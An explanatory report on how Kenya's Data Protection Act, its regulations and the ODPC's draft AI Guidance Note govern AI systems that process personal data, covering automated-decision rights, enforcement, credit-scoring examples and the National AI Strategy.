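# Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner and the governance of artificial intelligence

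## What is the ODPC, and why does a data protection law apply to AI?

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) is the Kenyan regulator that enforces the Data Protection Act of 2019, Kenya's general law on personal information. Kenya has no statute on artificial intelligence. The AI Bill now before the Senate would supply one and, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026), would also create a separate AI Commissioner, but a Senate committee has recommended against it. For now, a bank or ministry that runs an AI system on information about people in Kenya answers to the ODPC under the Data Protection Act, although the Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

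The Act applies to AI because its definitions are broad. Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019) defines "personal data" as any information relating to an identifiable person, and "processing" as any operation on such data, by machine or by hand, from collection to erasure. Training a credit model on customers' repayment histories is therefore processing, as are running the model on a new applicant and keeping the score afterwards. The ODPC takes the same view in its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts even a system's inferences about an identifiable person as personal data.

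### Whom the Act covers

Parliament passed the Act to give effect to two clauses of Article 31 of the 2010 Constitution, which gives every person a right to privacy. One clause bars the unnecessary demand or disclosure of information about a person's family or private affairs. The other protects the privacy of communications.

The data subject is the person the data is about. The data controller decides why and how to process the data, and a data processor handles it on the controller's behalf. If a bank buys credit scores from a software company, the bank is normally the controller and the company its processor. Under Section 42, a processor that goes beyond the controller's instructions becomes a controller for that processing. If the software company used the bank's customer records to train its own product without instructions to do so, it would take on a controller's full duties.

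The Act also covers foreign firms. It applies to controllers and processors established or resident in Kenya who process data there, and to those with no Kenyan presence who process the data of people located in Kenya. An overseas chatbot company with users in Kenya therefore has obligations under the Act, but getting it to meet them is harder. Immaculate Kassait, the first Data Commissioner, said as she left office that dependence on foreign platforms and limited local technical capacity weaken Kenya's position with multinationals, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Asked whether the country had enough control over data that foreign companies hold, she answered, "It's a yes and no".

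Controllers and processors above certain thresholds must register with the ODPC. All controllers and processors must have a lawful ground for processing, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. They must collect only the data needed for a stated purpose, keep it accurate, and tell people beforehand what they are collecting and why. They also need safeguards or consent before sending data abroad.

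Section 31 also requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller or processor must submit this written analysis of the risks, and of the measures against them, sixty days before processing starts. *The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, made in 2021 and published by Kenya Law, list several typical features of AI as high-risk, including automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale processing and innovative uses of new technology. Under the same regulations, if the Data Commissioner does not respond within sixty days, processing may begin and the assessment counts as approved. How much protection a DPIA gives in practice therefore depends on whether the Office has the staff to read it in time.

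The High Court enforced this duty against the government in 2021, when it quashed the decision to roll out the Huduma Card, a national identity card, for breaching Section 31 (Kenya Law, 2021).

### Section 35: decisions by machine alone

Most of the Act is not specific to AI. Section 35 comes closest to regulating it. It gives every data subject the right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and that have legal effects for them or significantly affect them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using automated means to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or movements.

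The right does not apply where the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the data subject, where a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards, or where the data subject has consented.

Mobile lending shows how broad these exceptions could be. Lenders in Kenya use algorithms to decide in real time who gets credit and on what terms, drawing on transaction histories, social network data and information about the borrower's phone, according to a University of Nairobi (2026) submission on the AI Bill. The submission adds that the Central Bank's 2022 rules for digital lenders acknowledge algorithmic lending but don't regulate how the algorithms make decisions. A lender whose app refuses an applicant can argue that automated scoring was necessary for entering into the loan contract, and that the applicant consented by ticking a box. The first argument depends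 on what counts as "necessary", since a person could review the file, though more slowly and at greater cost. The second depends on whether the consent was free. Under Section 32, one relevant factor is whether the lender demanded consent to processing that the loan did not need.

Even a lender that wins on both points still has duties. On the wording of Section 35, the exceptions lift only the right in its first subsection. The steps that follow apply whenever a controller or processor takes a significant decision by automated means alone:

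1. It must notify the data subject in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision solely by automated processing.
2. The data subject may then ask it to reconsider, or to take a new decision that does not rest solely on automated processing.
3. It must consider the request, including any relevant information the person supplies, comply with it, and report in writing what it did and what came of it.

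Section 35 gives a person the right to have an automated decision reconsidered, but does not guarantee a different outcome. Each step must happen within a "reasonable" time, with no deadline set in days. The lender must disclose that a machine made the decision, but the section does not require it to explain the reasons.

Regulation 22 of the General Regulations fills part of that gap. Anyone using automated decision-making must give the data subject meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. Controllers and processors must also prevent errors, use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", put measures in place to correct inaccuracies, and process data in a way that "eliminates discriminatory effects and bias". The data subject must be able to obtain human intervention and express their point of view.

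Read literally, the duty on bias is very demanding. It requires eliminating bias, whereas the duty on inaccuracies requires correcting them and minimising the risk of error. But Regulation 22 provides no test or metric for bias. Two common measures of fairness, equal approval rates across groups and equal error rates across groups, generally conflict when the groups repay at different rates, so a lender could satisfy one and fail the other. The regulation does not indicate which should prevail.

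### The Office and its powers

The Act requires the Data Commissioner, who heads the ODPC, to act independently. When the post is vacant, the Public Service Commission, the state body that recruits for public offices, advertises it, interviews a shortlist and sends the President three names in order of merit. The President nominates one, and the National Assembly must approve the choice. Candidates need a relevant degree, a master's degree and ten years' experience. Commissioners serve a single six-year term, so they face no political pressure over reappointment.

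The Commissioner can investigate on a complaint or on her own initiative, summon witnesses, demand documents and audit a company's systems. She can enter and search premises with a court warrant. If she finds a breach, she can serve an enforcement notice, which orders specific remedial steps and allows at least 21 days to complete them, or a penalty notice, which imposes a fine. Either notice can be appealed to the High Court.

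The Office can impose only small fines. Section 63, in Kenya Law's text, caps a penalty at five million shillings or, for a business, one per cent of the previous year's turnover, "whichever is lower". Every business with turnover above KSh 500 million therefore faces the same maximum of KSh 5 million, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a bank that earns KSh 50 billion. A start-up with turnover of KSh 20 million risks at most KSh 200,000. An enforcement notice has more force, because ignoring one without reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. For a large AI developer, an order to change how a system handles data could also cost far more than any fine the Office can impose.

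The Office is changing commissioners. Immaculate Kassait took up the post in November 2020 with fewer than ten staff, many on loan from other agencies, according to Wakoba's *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (2026). She recalled in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026) that some institutions replied to the regulator's first letters with "Who are you?" The Public Service Commission began searching for her successor in August 2026, according to Capital FM's *PSC Begins Search for New Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). allAfrica's *President Ruto Nominates Lydia Chelagat As Next Data Commissioner* (2026) reports that the Commission received 152 applications and shortlisted 13.

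President William Ruto nominated Lydia Sitienei Chelagat (some reports reverse her last two names) as Data Commissioner on 9 November. She was then legal director at the Communications Authority, the telecoms and broadcasting regulator. Capital FM's *Parliament Approves Lydia Sitieinei's Appointment As Data Commissioner* (2026), published on 2 December, describes Parliament's vote as clearing the way for her to take office. A search found no later report of her swearing-in. Kihaki reports in *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones* that she promised tougher enforcement and public awareness campaigns during vetting. She has made no known statement about AI.

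### The enforcement record

Chelagat inherits a much busier office than the one Kassait started. According to Wakoba, the ODPC had registered 7,223 controllers and processors by 2024 and more than 15,000 by early 2026, by which time it had handled 9,061 complaints. In January 2026 Kassait reported 357 determinations (formal rulings on complaints), 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices, according to allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants*. That is roughly one determination for every 25 complaints. The ratio alone doesn't prove neglect, because the Act lets the Commissioner settle disputes by mediation and some complaints will have had no merit. Still, 20 penalty notices in about five years is low for a country with over 15,000 registered controllers and processors.

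Compensation has been the more active remedy. The ODPC had made 184 compensation orders by January 2026, and payouts had reached KSh 30 million by February, according to TechTrendsKE's *ODPC Signals Tighter Privacy Enforcement as Payouts Hit Sh30 Million* (2026). The legal basis for these orders now looks less secure. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the High Court set aside an award against a clinic because the ODPC had not given it a hearing. The judge also remarked that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages. Section 65 entitles a person to compensation for harm, including distress, but does not name the body that assesses the amount. Because the decision rested on the lack of a hearing, it is unclear how much weight other judges will give the remark. The complaint returns to the ODPC in January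 2027.

The best-known case of Kassait's term concerned Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency-linked identity project that gave Kenyans digital tokens in exchange for scans of their irises. In May 2025 the High Court ordered the deletion, under the ODPC's supervision, of the biometric data that the project had collected unlawfully. In January 2026 the Office confirmed that Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, had deleted the data, and said it had checked this with an audit. Kenyan orders against foreign technology companies can evidently be enforced, though this one concerned the collection of data rather than its use in algorithmic decisions.

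A search found no ODPC determination or final court judgment that applies Section 35. The closest case is a dispute about traffic fines. In March 2026 the High Court suspended the Instant Fines Traffic Management System, which the National Transport and Safety Authority (NTSA) had just launched, after a petition by the advocacy group Sheria Mtaani and the advocate Shadrack Wambui. The petitioners argued that an algorithm alone was deciding who had committed an offence, in breach of Section 35 and of the rules on transparency and human intervention, according to Law and Power Kenya's *High Court stops enforcement of NTSA automated fine system*. They also invoked the constitutional presumption of innocence.

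Justice Bahati Mwamuye barred the NTSA from issuing or enforcing penalties "produced through algorithmic or other automated decision-making systems", as quoted in Nation. This was a conservatory order, which preserves the position until a full hearing, so it did not decide what Section 35 means. The NTSA launched a new version of the system on 1 June. *Judge orders NTSA to keep audit trail of instant fines* (Gitonga, 2026) reports that, in a fresh case, the same judge at first allowed the new version to operate on condition that the NTSA kept a record of every payment. By 7 June, a Techweez (2026) headline reported that the High Court had frozen the system days after its launch.

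A real argument for the NTSA's side is that automatic fines leave traffic police less discretion and so fewer chances to take bribes. JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights* (2026) acknowledges this benefit, though the commentary otherwise warns of punishment without due process. If a court does rule on Section 35, the outcome may well depend on whether any traffic law both authorises automated penalties and contains suitable safeguards for motorists, as the second exception requires.

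### Where the Act stops

The Act covers only personal data, so the ODPC has no authority over an AI system that handles none, such as one that forecasts rainfall or runs a bottling line. Training a system only on properly anonymised records also falls outside the Act. Security agencies are largely exempt because section 51 exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest, although basic principles such as lawfulness and data minimisation still apply. Under the General Regulations, the national security organs qualify for this exemption whenever they act within their mandate.

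The second limit is the word "solely". Regulation 22 defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement", so a decision might fall outside that definition if a loan officer merely glances at a score and clicks "reject". The ODPC's guidance of July 2026 inserts the word "meaningful" before "human involvement", which would bring such a decision back within the definition. Regulations outrank guidance, so a company could argue that Regulation 22's wording should prevail. But the regulation's definition applies only to that regulation, and a court interpreting Section 35 would be free to prefer the ODPC's reading.

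The answer matters a great deal to people whom algorithms treat unfairly without anyone intending it. In *A review of the adequacy of Kenya's and South Africa's data protection laws*, Genga (2025) argues that automated decisions are spreading in sectors that have long excluded people with disabilities, such as employment and healthcare. Her Kenyan examples of automated systems include the lender Tala and the government's housing portal, Boma Yangu. A model that learns from past decisions copies the prejudice in them. Amazon, for example, had to abandon a recruitment tool that favoured men because it had learned mostly from men's CVs.

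Proxies are harder to detect. A proxy is a neutral-looking feature that correlates with a protected trait, as a postal code does with ethnicity where communities live apart. Genga points out that software can infer that someone is blind from their use of a screen reader, even if they have never disclosed it, and a company could then raise their insurance premium or withhold a job advert. Under the UN disability convention, which Kenya has ratified, discrimination includes any exclusion whose effect is to impair equal rights, so lack of intent is no defence.

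The Act only partly addresses this problem. Its definition of profiling mentions disability, but its list of sensitive personal data names "health status" instead. For data about her screen reader to count as sensitive, a blind applicant would have to argue successfully that it reveals her health status. Regulation 22's duty to eliminate discriminatory effects would help her directly, but only if no human took part in the decision. If software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, Section 35 and Regulation 22 might not apply to the applicant ranked 350th, because a person made the final choice. She would have to rely on the Act's general duty to process data fairly, which under the General Regulations includes eliminating discrimination, and she would first have to discover that software had ranked her.

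## What does the ODPC require of AI systems that use personal data?

The ODPC set out its requirements in the Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Guidance Note), dated July 2026, which applies the Data Protection Act and its regulations to AI. It applies to any public or private body that develops AI systems trained on personal data, deploys systems that process such data, buys AI services that involve it, or uses AI in automated decisions about people. A hospital that rents an AI diagnostic tool therefore can't leave compliance to the vendor.

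The AI note is probably still a consultation draft. PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses*, a trade-press report, describes a document marked as a draft, with no commencement date. Its contents page lists a foreword, but the foreword is missing and a software error appears in place of its page number. The ODPC's *Guidance Notes for Public Sector* (2025), by contrast, has a foreword signed by the Data Commissioner. From 1 to 17 August, the ODPC took comments on a companion note that has the same date as the AI note, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidance Note on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A search found no final version of the AI note, so its wording may change.

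Even a final version of the note would be guidance, not law. Its stated purpose is to explain duties that the Act and regulations already impose. Although the ODPC writes "shall" throughout and calls the note a "minimum standard", the legal force of each requirement depends on the provision it explains.

The ODPC considers inferences such as credit scores to be personal data, so a borrower can ask to see her score under Section 26 and have it reviewed under Section 40 if it rests on inaccurate data. The ODPC adds that if a system infers someone's health or ethnicity from neutral inputs, the inference may be sensitive personal data, which requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis. That would help a blind job applicant whose screen reader reveals her disability.

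### Training data

Under the note, training on personal data needs its own lawful basis. An organisation that holds data for another purpose must either find a new basis or show that training is compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on the nature of the data, what people would reasonably expect and how the new use could affect them. In the ODPC's example, a public hospital cannot simply hand patient records to a company developing a diagnostic tool for sale. A bank using its customers' transactions to improve its own fraud detector would have a better case, but the ODPC gives no example of a compatible use.

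The ODPC does not ban web scraping outright, but it says that public availability "does not, of itself, provide a lawful basis" for training. A firm that wants to train a language model on social media posts must first check whether people published them in a way that permits this use, whether Section 30 provides a lawful basis, and whether anonymised or synthetic text would work instead. If the firm buys a dataset, it must check that the seller collected the data lawfully. PPC Land notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a similar position on scraping in guidelines it adopted on 7 July 2026.

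Once training ends, the developer must delete or anonymise the training data unless it has a separate lawful basis for keeping it. This could make the regular bias audits that the ODPC also requires harder, because an auditor who finds that a model rejects too many women may need the original data to work out why. A developer could argue that the audit itself justifies keeping the data, but the ODPC does not address this argument.

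Deleting the dataset doesn't necessarily remove a person's information from the model. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, or weights, and one person's record may have slightly influenced many of them. Attackers can sometimes use those traces to reconstruct training data (a model inversion attack) or to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set (a membership inference attack).

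When someone has a right to erasure, the ODPC requires the organisation to remove their data from its training datasets. If removing it from the model is "not technically feasible", the organisation must document why, take other measures to reduce the risk, and keep a procedure for handling such requests. The ODPC does not specify those measures or define "feasible". A developer that still has the rest of the dataset can usually retrain the model without one record, but retraining costs money, so the strength of this right depends largely on whether cost can make removal infeasible.

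### From design to disposal

The ODPC divides a system's life into seven stages:

1. At the design stage, the organisation defines the system's purpose and asks whether it could work with less personal data or none.
2. When collecting data, it applies the rules above and checks that the data is accurate and representative.
3. During training, it secures the data, tests for bias and, where feasible, uses techniques such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person.
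4. Before launch, it signs off the impact assessment, compares accuracy across demographic groups and tests whether people can actually obtain a human review.
5. At deployment, it updates its privacy notice and registration, signs contracts with vendors and trains staff.
6. In operation, it watches for drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions change), keeps logs and an incident register, and commissions periodic audits.
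7. At retirement, it deletes the data and checks whether anyone could recover personal data from the weights.

A replacement system starts again at stage 1. At every stage, an organisation has 72 hours to report a data breach that puts people at risk. The ODPC counts the theft of a model or deliberate manipulation of its outputs as a possible breach.

The ODPC also expects each organisation to have an AI governance committee or an equivalent body. Few seem ready for this. allAfrica's *Four in Five Kenyan Organisations Surveyed Have No One Formally Responsible* (2026) reports on a survey by the national chamber of commerce and the company Akili AI. In the survey, 99 per cent of organisations used AI, but four in five had nobody designated to manage its risks and three in four had no formal AI policy. The 214 responses came from two industry summits, one of them on cybersecurity, so the survey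 may well overstate how prepared Kenyan organisations are as a whole.

### High-risk uses

The ODPC treats seven kinds of AI as high-risk. For each, it requires at least an impact assessment, the involvement of a data protection officer (an adviser who monitors an organisation's compliance), meaningful human review of automated decisions, and regular algorithmic audits. It also sets further requirements specific to most of the seven.

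| High-risk category | Main additional duties |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring and financial decisions | Explain the main scoring factors on request; audit outputs for bias |
| Health diagnostics and clinical support | Obtain explicit consent or have a specific legal basis; comply with the Digital Health Act |
| Biometric recognition | Obtain explicit consent or have a statutory basis; no real-time surveillance without specific legal authority |
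| Employment screening and monitoring | Tell candidates and staff; have a person review hiring and dismissal recommendations |
| Education | Obtain parental consent; no commercial profiling of children |
| Generative AI platforms | Audit training data; monitor outputs for personal data |
| Law enforcement and public safety | Have specific statutory authority and independent oversight |

A separate annex sorts twelve common uses by whether they need an impact assessment.

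| Impact assessment | Uses |
|---|---|
| Required | Credit scoring; health diagnostics; facial recognition of customers; content recommendation on consumer platforms; student assessment; recruitment screening; payment fraud detection; employee productivity monitoring |
| Required unless a documented assessment finds low risk | Generative chatbot with no personal data input; internal email spam filter; translation of anonymised text |
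| Not required | Predictive maintenance of industrial equipment without personal data |

The first row surprisingly includes content recommendation. PPC Land notes that European regulators have debated for years whether recommending content amounts to an automated decision about a person. The ODPC requires an assessment either way. Its reason is large-scale profiling, which fits a streaming platform much better than a small online shop, but the entry has no size threshold.

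### Generative AI

The ODPC words most of its specific advice on systems that generate text, images or other content as "should, where applicable" rather than "shall". Organisations should document a lawful basis for all personal data used to train, fine-tune or test the system, including data from public sources and users' own conversations. They should test whether the system reproduces personal data from its training set or from prompts, and guard against false statements about real people. They should tell users when they could mistake AI output for a person's work, and give people a way to have their data corrected or deleted.

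The ODPC's advice also covers organisations that use AI systems they did not develop. A Nairobi start-up that builds a customer service bot on an overseas company's model has little chance of finding out what personal data the model was trained on. The ODPC recommends contracts that divide responsibility between the parties in such cases, but a small customer can rarely negotiate a large AI company's terms.

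### A refused loan, step by step

Many Kenyans are likely to encounter these rules through credit scoring. A Central Bank survey covered by Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders* found that half of lenders had adopted AI and 65 per cent of those used it to score credit risk, or about a third of all lenders surveyed. Suppose a market trader in Kisumu applies for KSh 15,000 through a digital lender's app, and the lender's model refuses her within seconds. The Act, the regulations and the ODPC's note together produce the following sequence.

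1. Before launch, the lender registers with the ODPC, or updates its registration to include the scoring system, under the Registration Regulations of 2021.
2. It documents a lawful basis under Section 30. The ODPC accepts contract for the data that the loan assessment needs. It rejects consent where a borrower must give it to get the service, which weakens the tick-box defence. Under the data minimisation principle in Section 25, the lender cannot collect her contact list or social media activity.
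3. It carries out an impact assessment under Section 31 and submits it to the ODPC sixty days before processing starts.
4. Its privacy notice, under Section 29, tells her that a model will score her, which data it will use, how the score affects her application and that she can ask for human review.
5. When the model refuses her, the lender must notify her in writing under Section 35 that the decision was automated.
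6. If she asks why, Regulation 22 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic. For credit, the ODPC takes this to mean the principal factors behind the score, such as irregular income.
7. She can request human review under Section 35. The ODPC expects a reviewer with the authority to reverse the decision. If the model counted a repaid loan as unpaid, she can also have the record corrected under Section 40.
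8. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the ODPC under the Complaints Handling and Enforcement Regulations of 2021. The Office has a branch in Kisumu, one of eight regional offices that allAfrica lists.

Organisations that rely only on the AI Guidance Note could get step 3 wrong, because the Note omits the Act's sixty-day deadline, which the ODPC repeated in its 2025 guidance for public bodies. Under the Note's checklist, organisations are to complete the assessment before deployment and keep it "for inspection". A lender that followed only that checklist would breach Section 31. It could also complete the assessment too late, because training already counts as processing and the lifecycle section schedules the full assessment for stage 4, after training.

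At step 6, the lender may cite commercial secrecy. Ndolo, Muchiri and colleagues (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that controllers must disclose the logic of automated decisions only to the extent that doing so does not harm trade secrets or intellectual property. A lender can probably give the main reasons for a refusal without revealing its formula, so the trader should still receive some explanation.

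### Where the note goes beyond the Act

The note and the Act differ most on whether a lender may automate refusals at all. The ODPC omits Section 35's exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and consent, and tells organisations to ensure that significant decisions "are not made solely by automated means without meaningful human involvement". Yet the same passage sets out duties for organisations that do make decisions this way.

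The difference matters for mobile lending. Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, writes in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that the country's 256 licensed digital lenders have issued 8.37 million loans, and that they use models instead of credit officers to assess applications. If the contract exception applies, staff need to re-examine a decision only when the applicant asks. On a literal reading of the note, a person would have to take a meaningful part in every decision, which would end instant lending in its present form.

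The omission does not seem to be a considered change of view. The ODPC's 2025 public-sector guidance listed all three exceptions, although its worked examples favoured human involvement. In one, a youth fund sets loan amounts automatically, and the ODPC concluded that the process "must involve human intervention". The AI note does say in general terms that data subjects' rights "are not absolute", so it could be read as allowing the exceptions. A lender that could prove an exception applies should win on this point in court, because guidance cannot repeal a section of an Act.

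The ODPC's compliance checklist also goes beyond Section 35 by requiring human review for systems that "make or significantly contribute to" decisions. That would cover a job applicant whom software ranked 350th out of 400, even if a recruiter made the final choice. This wider rule is arguably fairer, because a low ranking can decide the outcome as surely as a refusal can. But it conflicts with the word "solely" in Section 35, and the ODPC describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool. To enforce the wider rule, the ODPC would probably have to rely on the general duty of fairness in Section 25.

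The note is also inconsistent about data protection officers, as PPC Land also noted. It calls them "mandatory" for health and biometric AI, but elsewhere acknowledges that under Section 24 an organisation "may" appoint one and describes the appointment as "strongly advisable". A hospital fined solely for having no officer would have strong grounds for appeal. The ODPC's *Draft Guidance Notes* invited comments by 15 May 2026 on four drafts, including a separate note on data protection officers that could resolve the inconsistency.

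Other requirements that the Act does not state explicitly, such as algorithmic audits and governance committees, have a stronger legal basis. Section 41 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect data, and the ODPC could argue that a lender that scores millions of people without ever auditing its model has not taken them. It would have to show this from the facts, because citing the note would not be enough.

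### Earlier guidance and reactions

The ODPC issued guidance for particular sectors before it issued guidance on AI. Its May 2026 bulletin (ODPC, 2026) lists notes on digital credit, health data, biometrics and children's data. *New Sector Specific Data Protection Guidelines* (2025), by the international law firm CMS, records that the Office published eight sector notes on a single day in November 2025. In July 2026 the Office began issuing guidance on technologies, with the AI note and two companion notes.

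The ODPC's *Guidance Note on Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers connected devices, cloud computing, blockchain, biometric recognition, virtual reality, connected vehicles and drones. Like the AI note, it addresses facial recognition, and it distinguishes between checking a face against one record, searching for it among many, and mass surveillance. The ODPC's *Guidance Note on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) covers techniques for protecting personal data during processing.

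Published reactions are few. In Mwanaspoti's *New data guidelines good for consumer protection*, the managing partner of Maudhui House, a public affairs consultancy, welcomes the notes but doubts that the ODPC can enforce them against firms with no presence in Kenya. The writer also expects problems with AI products to surface only when consumers complain, after the harm is done, and wants other regulators to share the work.

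Mutiso's article shows what one part of the lending industry wants, although it never mentions the AI Guidance Note. He asks for clear reasons for automated refusals, a way for borrowers to correct their data, and human review on request. Kenyan law already provides for all three, at least on the ODPC's reading. The ODPC puts all AI credit scoring in its high-risk category, but Mutiso argues that a simple scorecard which a supervisor can read in an afternoon should not carry the same burden as an opaque, self-learning system. He also differs from the ODPC in wanting the Central Bank to lead on AI in finance, so that "no lender answers to five agencies for one model".

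Civil society groups have focused on the ICT ministry's separate draft AI policy. In an August submission, CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, called for stronger human rights protections and closer alignment with regional and international AI frameworks (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). A search found no published civil society submission on the ODPC's note.

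## What part does the National AI Strategy give the ODPC?

The National AI Strategy gives the ODPC no specific task. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) mentions the Office twice in 88 pages, once as a user of AI and once in a table of interested parties. Most of its action plan names no body to do the work. For work close to the ODPC's, the strategy suggests the ICT ministry, the Ombudsman or an institution that does not exist yet, where it suggests a body at all.

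The ICT ministry launched the strategy in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, before more than 500 people from government, industry and academia, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. Work on it had begun in April 2024, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. Staff at CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University, helped draft the strategy. Germany and the European Union paid for the work.

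The strategy is government policy, not law, so it cannot create an offence or move a power from one regulator to another, and a lender that ignores it breaks no rule. The ODPC's authority comes from the Act, so leaving the Office out of the strategy does not reduce that authority. However, the Office could lose influence, staff and money if the ministry builds new institutions without it.

The National AI Strategy has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance is one of four "enablers" that support them, alongside talent, investment and ethics. The strategy proposes starting with a national AI policy, "soft" regulation and sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision. An AI law would follow "as AI matures in Kenya".

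### Two mentions of the Office

One of the two mentions concerns Linda Data, an ODPC platform where an AI chatbot answers the public's questions about data protection. The National AI Strategy cites the platform as an example of a government agency embracing AI.

The other is in an exercise that scored eight groups on their interest in the strategy and their influence over it. "Interest" meant a group's right to expect the strategy to address its needs, and "influence" meant its power to reward or sanction the strategy. Regulators, with the ODPC listed first, scored low on interest and high on influence, and the advice was to keep them informed. Developers, researchers and investors scored high on both, so they "must be involved".

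That table was a tool for planning consultation, and it doesn't settle who will regulate AI. The result is still odd, because the ODPC enforces the Act, and the strategy elsewhere credits the Act with regulating automated decision-making. The ODPC also had nobody on the steering committee or among the 24 people the strategy's annex lists in the working group. Those 24 included two people from the telecoms company Safaricom, one from Microsoft and one from the Kenya Bureau of Standards. The drafters did interview government representatives, so the ODPC may have had a say that way.

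The National AI Strategy gives more attention to the Data Protection Act than to the ODPC, which enforces it. The Act appears in the strategy's tables of strengths, limitations and opportunities. The strategy counts it as part of a "robust" body of existing law that offers some redress when AI does harm, but also calls that body of law "insufficient to address the complexities of AI". These assessments can both be true, because the Act covers only personal data. The strategy also describes Kenya's regulation of AI as fragmented, with several bodies working independently. To address this, it proposes at least four new bodies: a data governance office, a committee to coordinate it, an AI task force inside that committee, and a national institute for AI risk and safety.

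### Who would do the work

The strategy's action tables list objectives, flagship projects, outcomes and performance indicators, but not the responsible body or the deadline. CIPIT's *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* goes through the projects one by one, and none of them belongs to the ODPC, though several overlap with the ODPC's existing work.

| Action in the strategy | Body suggested | What the ODPC already does |
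|---|---|---|
| Coordinate data governance | Data Governance Office in the ICT ministry, with a committee and AI task force | Enforces the Act's rules on sharing personal data |
| Receive complaints about AI | The Ombudsman, as an example | Decides complaints about personal data |
| Assess the ethical impact of public-sector AI | None | Receives impact assessments under Section 31 |
| Set and audit safety standards | None for the standards; a new risk and safety institute is a separate project | Issues guidance on testing and auditing AI |
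| Strengthen data residency rules | None | Supervises transfers of personal data abroad |

The National AI Strategy doesn't name the ODPC as a member of the data committee, but the ODPC could still get a seat, since the committee is to include "key data actors" from selected ministries, counties and agencies.

The complaints proposal would affect the public most directly. Kenya's Ombudsman, the Commission on Administrative Justice, deals with maladministration by public bodies. It would suit a pensioner whose benefits a ministry's algorithm had stopped, but not a trader refused a loan by a private lender's model. The ODPC can take both cases if they involve personal data. The strategy's measure of success here is a fall in reported incidents of harmful AI behaviour, "such as data breaches, privacy violations", which people already take to the ODPC. This measure is poor because reports would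 also fall if people gave up complaining.

The National AI Strategy does not say whether Parliament should amend the Data Protection Act. Its list of laws to review covers employment, intellectual property and computer misuse, and ends with "etc.". It also calls for East African countries to harmonise their data laws so that data can cross borders securely, which could well mean changing the Act's rules on transfers.

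The National AI Strategy sets no dates for its governance or data projects, but it plans for three AI-capable data centres and a national semiconductor plant within five years.

A later implementation roadmap was supposed to fill in the strategy's detail. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2025) dates its release to 31 December 2025 and lists it as "under deliberation". The executive summary of the Government of Kenya's *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) sets five priorities, from digital infrastructure to "agile governance". It promises an adaptive regulatory framework and ethical oversight mechanisms but doesn't name anyone to run them.

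Some commentary makes the strategy sound more definite than its text supports. Thiga (2026), in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*, writes that a proposed AI task force, academia, business and civil society would oversee implementation, on a timetable still to be determined. The strategy's action tables make the general AI task force part of the data governance committee and give it no stated authority over the rest of the plan. The consultancy EY, in *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), tells clients that the strategy reduces regulatory uncertainty. The strategy does show the direction of policy, but it doesn't specify which regulator will inspect a company's model in 2028.

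### More data, and more control over it

The data pillar has two aims that can conflict. The first is to make more data available. The strategy cites an index on which Kenya scored 44 per cent for data availability, and says government records are often undigitised or confined to one ministry. Its plan includes incentives for sharing, national quality standards and local "data labs" where developers could use clean, ready-made datasets.

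The other aim is to keep more control over data within Kenya. The country relies heavily on foreign data centres, and the National AI Strategy reports widespread fears of "data colonialism", in which large technology companies extract Kenyans' data for their own benefit. The strategy therefore seeks to "enhance data residency requirements", regulate access to data collected from Kenyans, and control its flow across borders.

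The Act limits the first aim and already partly achieves the second. For example, one of the strategy's priority projects is a chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and childbirth in local languages. Real messages between patients and nurses would be excellent training material. A county hospital might have thousands of these messages, and a Nairobi start-up might ask for a copy.

Because the hospital collected the messages to provide care, the ODPC's limits on reusing data for training apply. If the start-up trains its model on a cloud service abroad, the rules on transfers also apply. The ODPC's *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* lists four bases for a transfer: appropriate safeguards, an adequacy decision by the Data Commissioner (a finding that the destination protects data to an equivalent level), necessity, or the person's consent. Any further use, including the transfer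 itself, must be compatible with the original purpose. The test is stricter for health data because Section 49 of the Act requires both consent and confirmation of safeguards before anyone processes sensitive data outside Kenya.

The hospital could avoid all this by anonymising the messages, but that is hard. Patients mention names, villages, dates and relatives, and removing enough to hide who they are may also remove details the chatbot needs.

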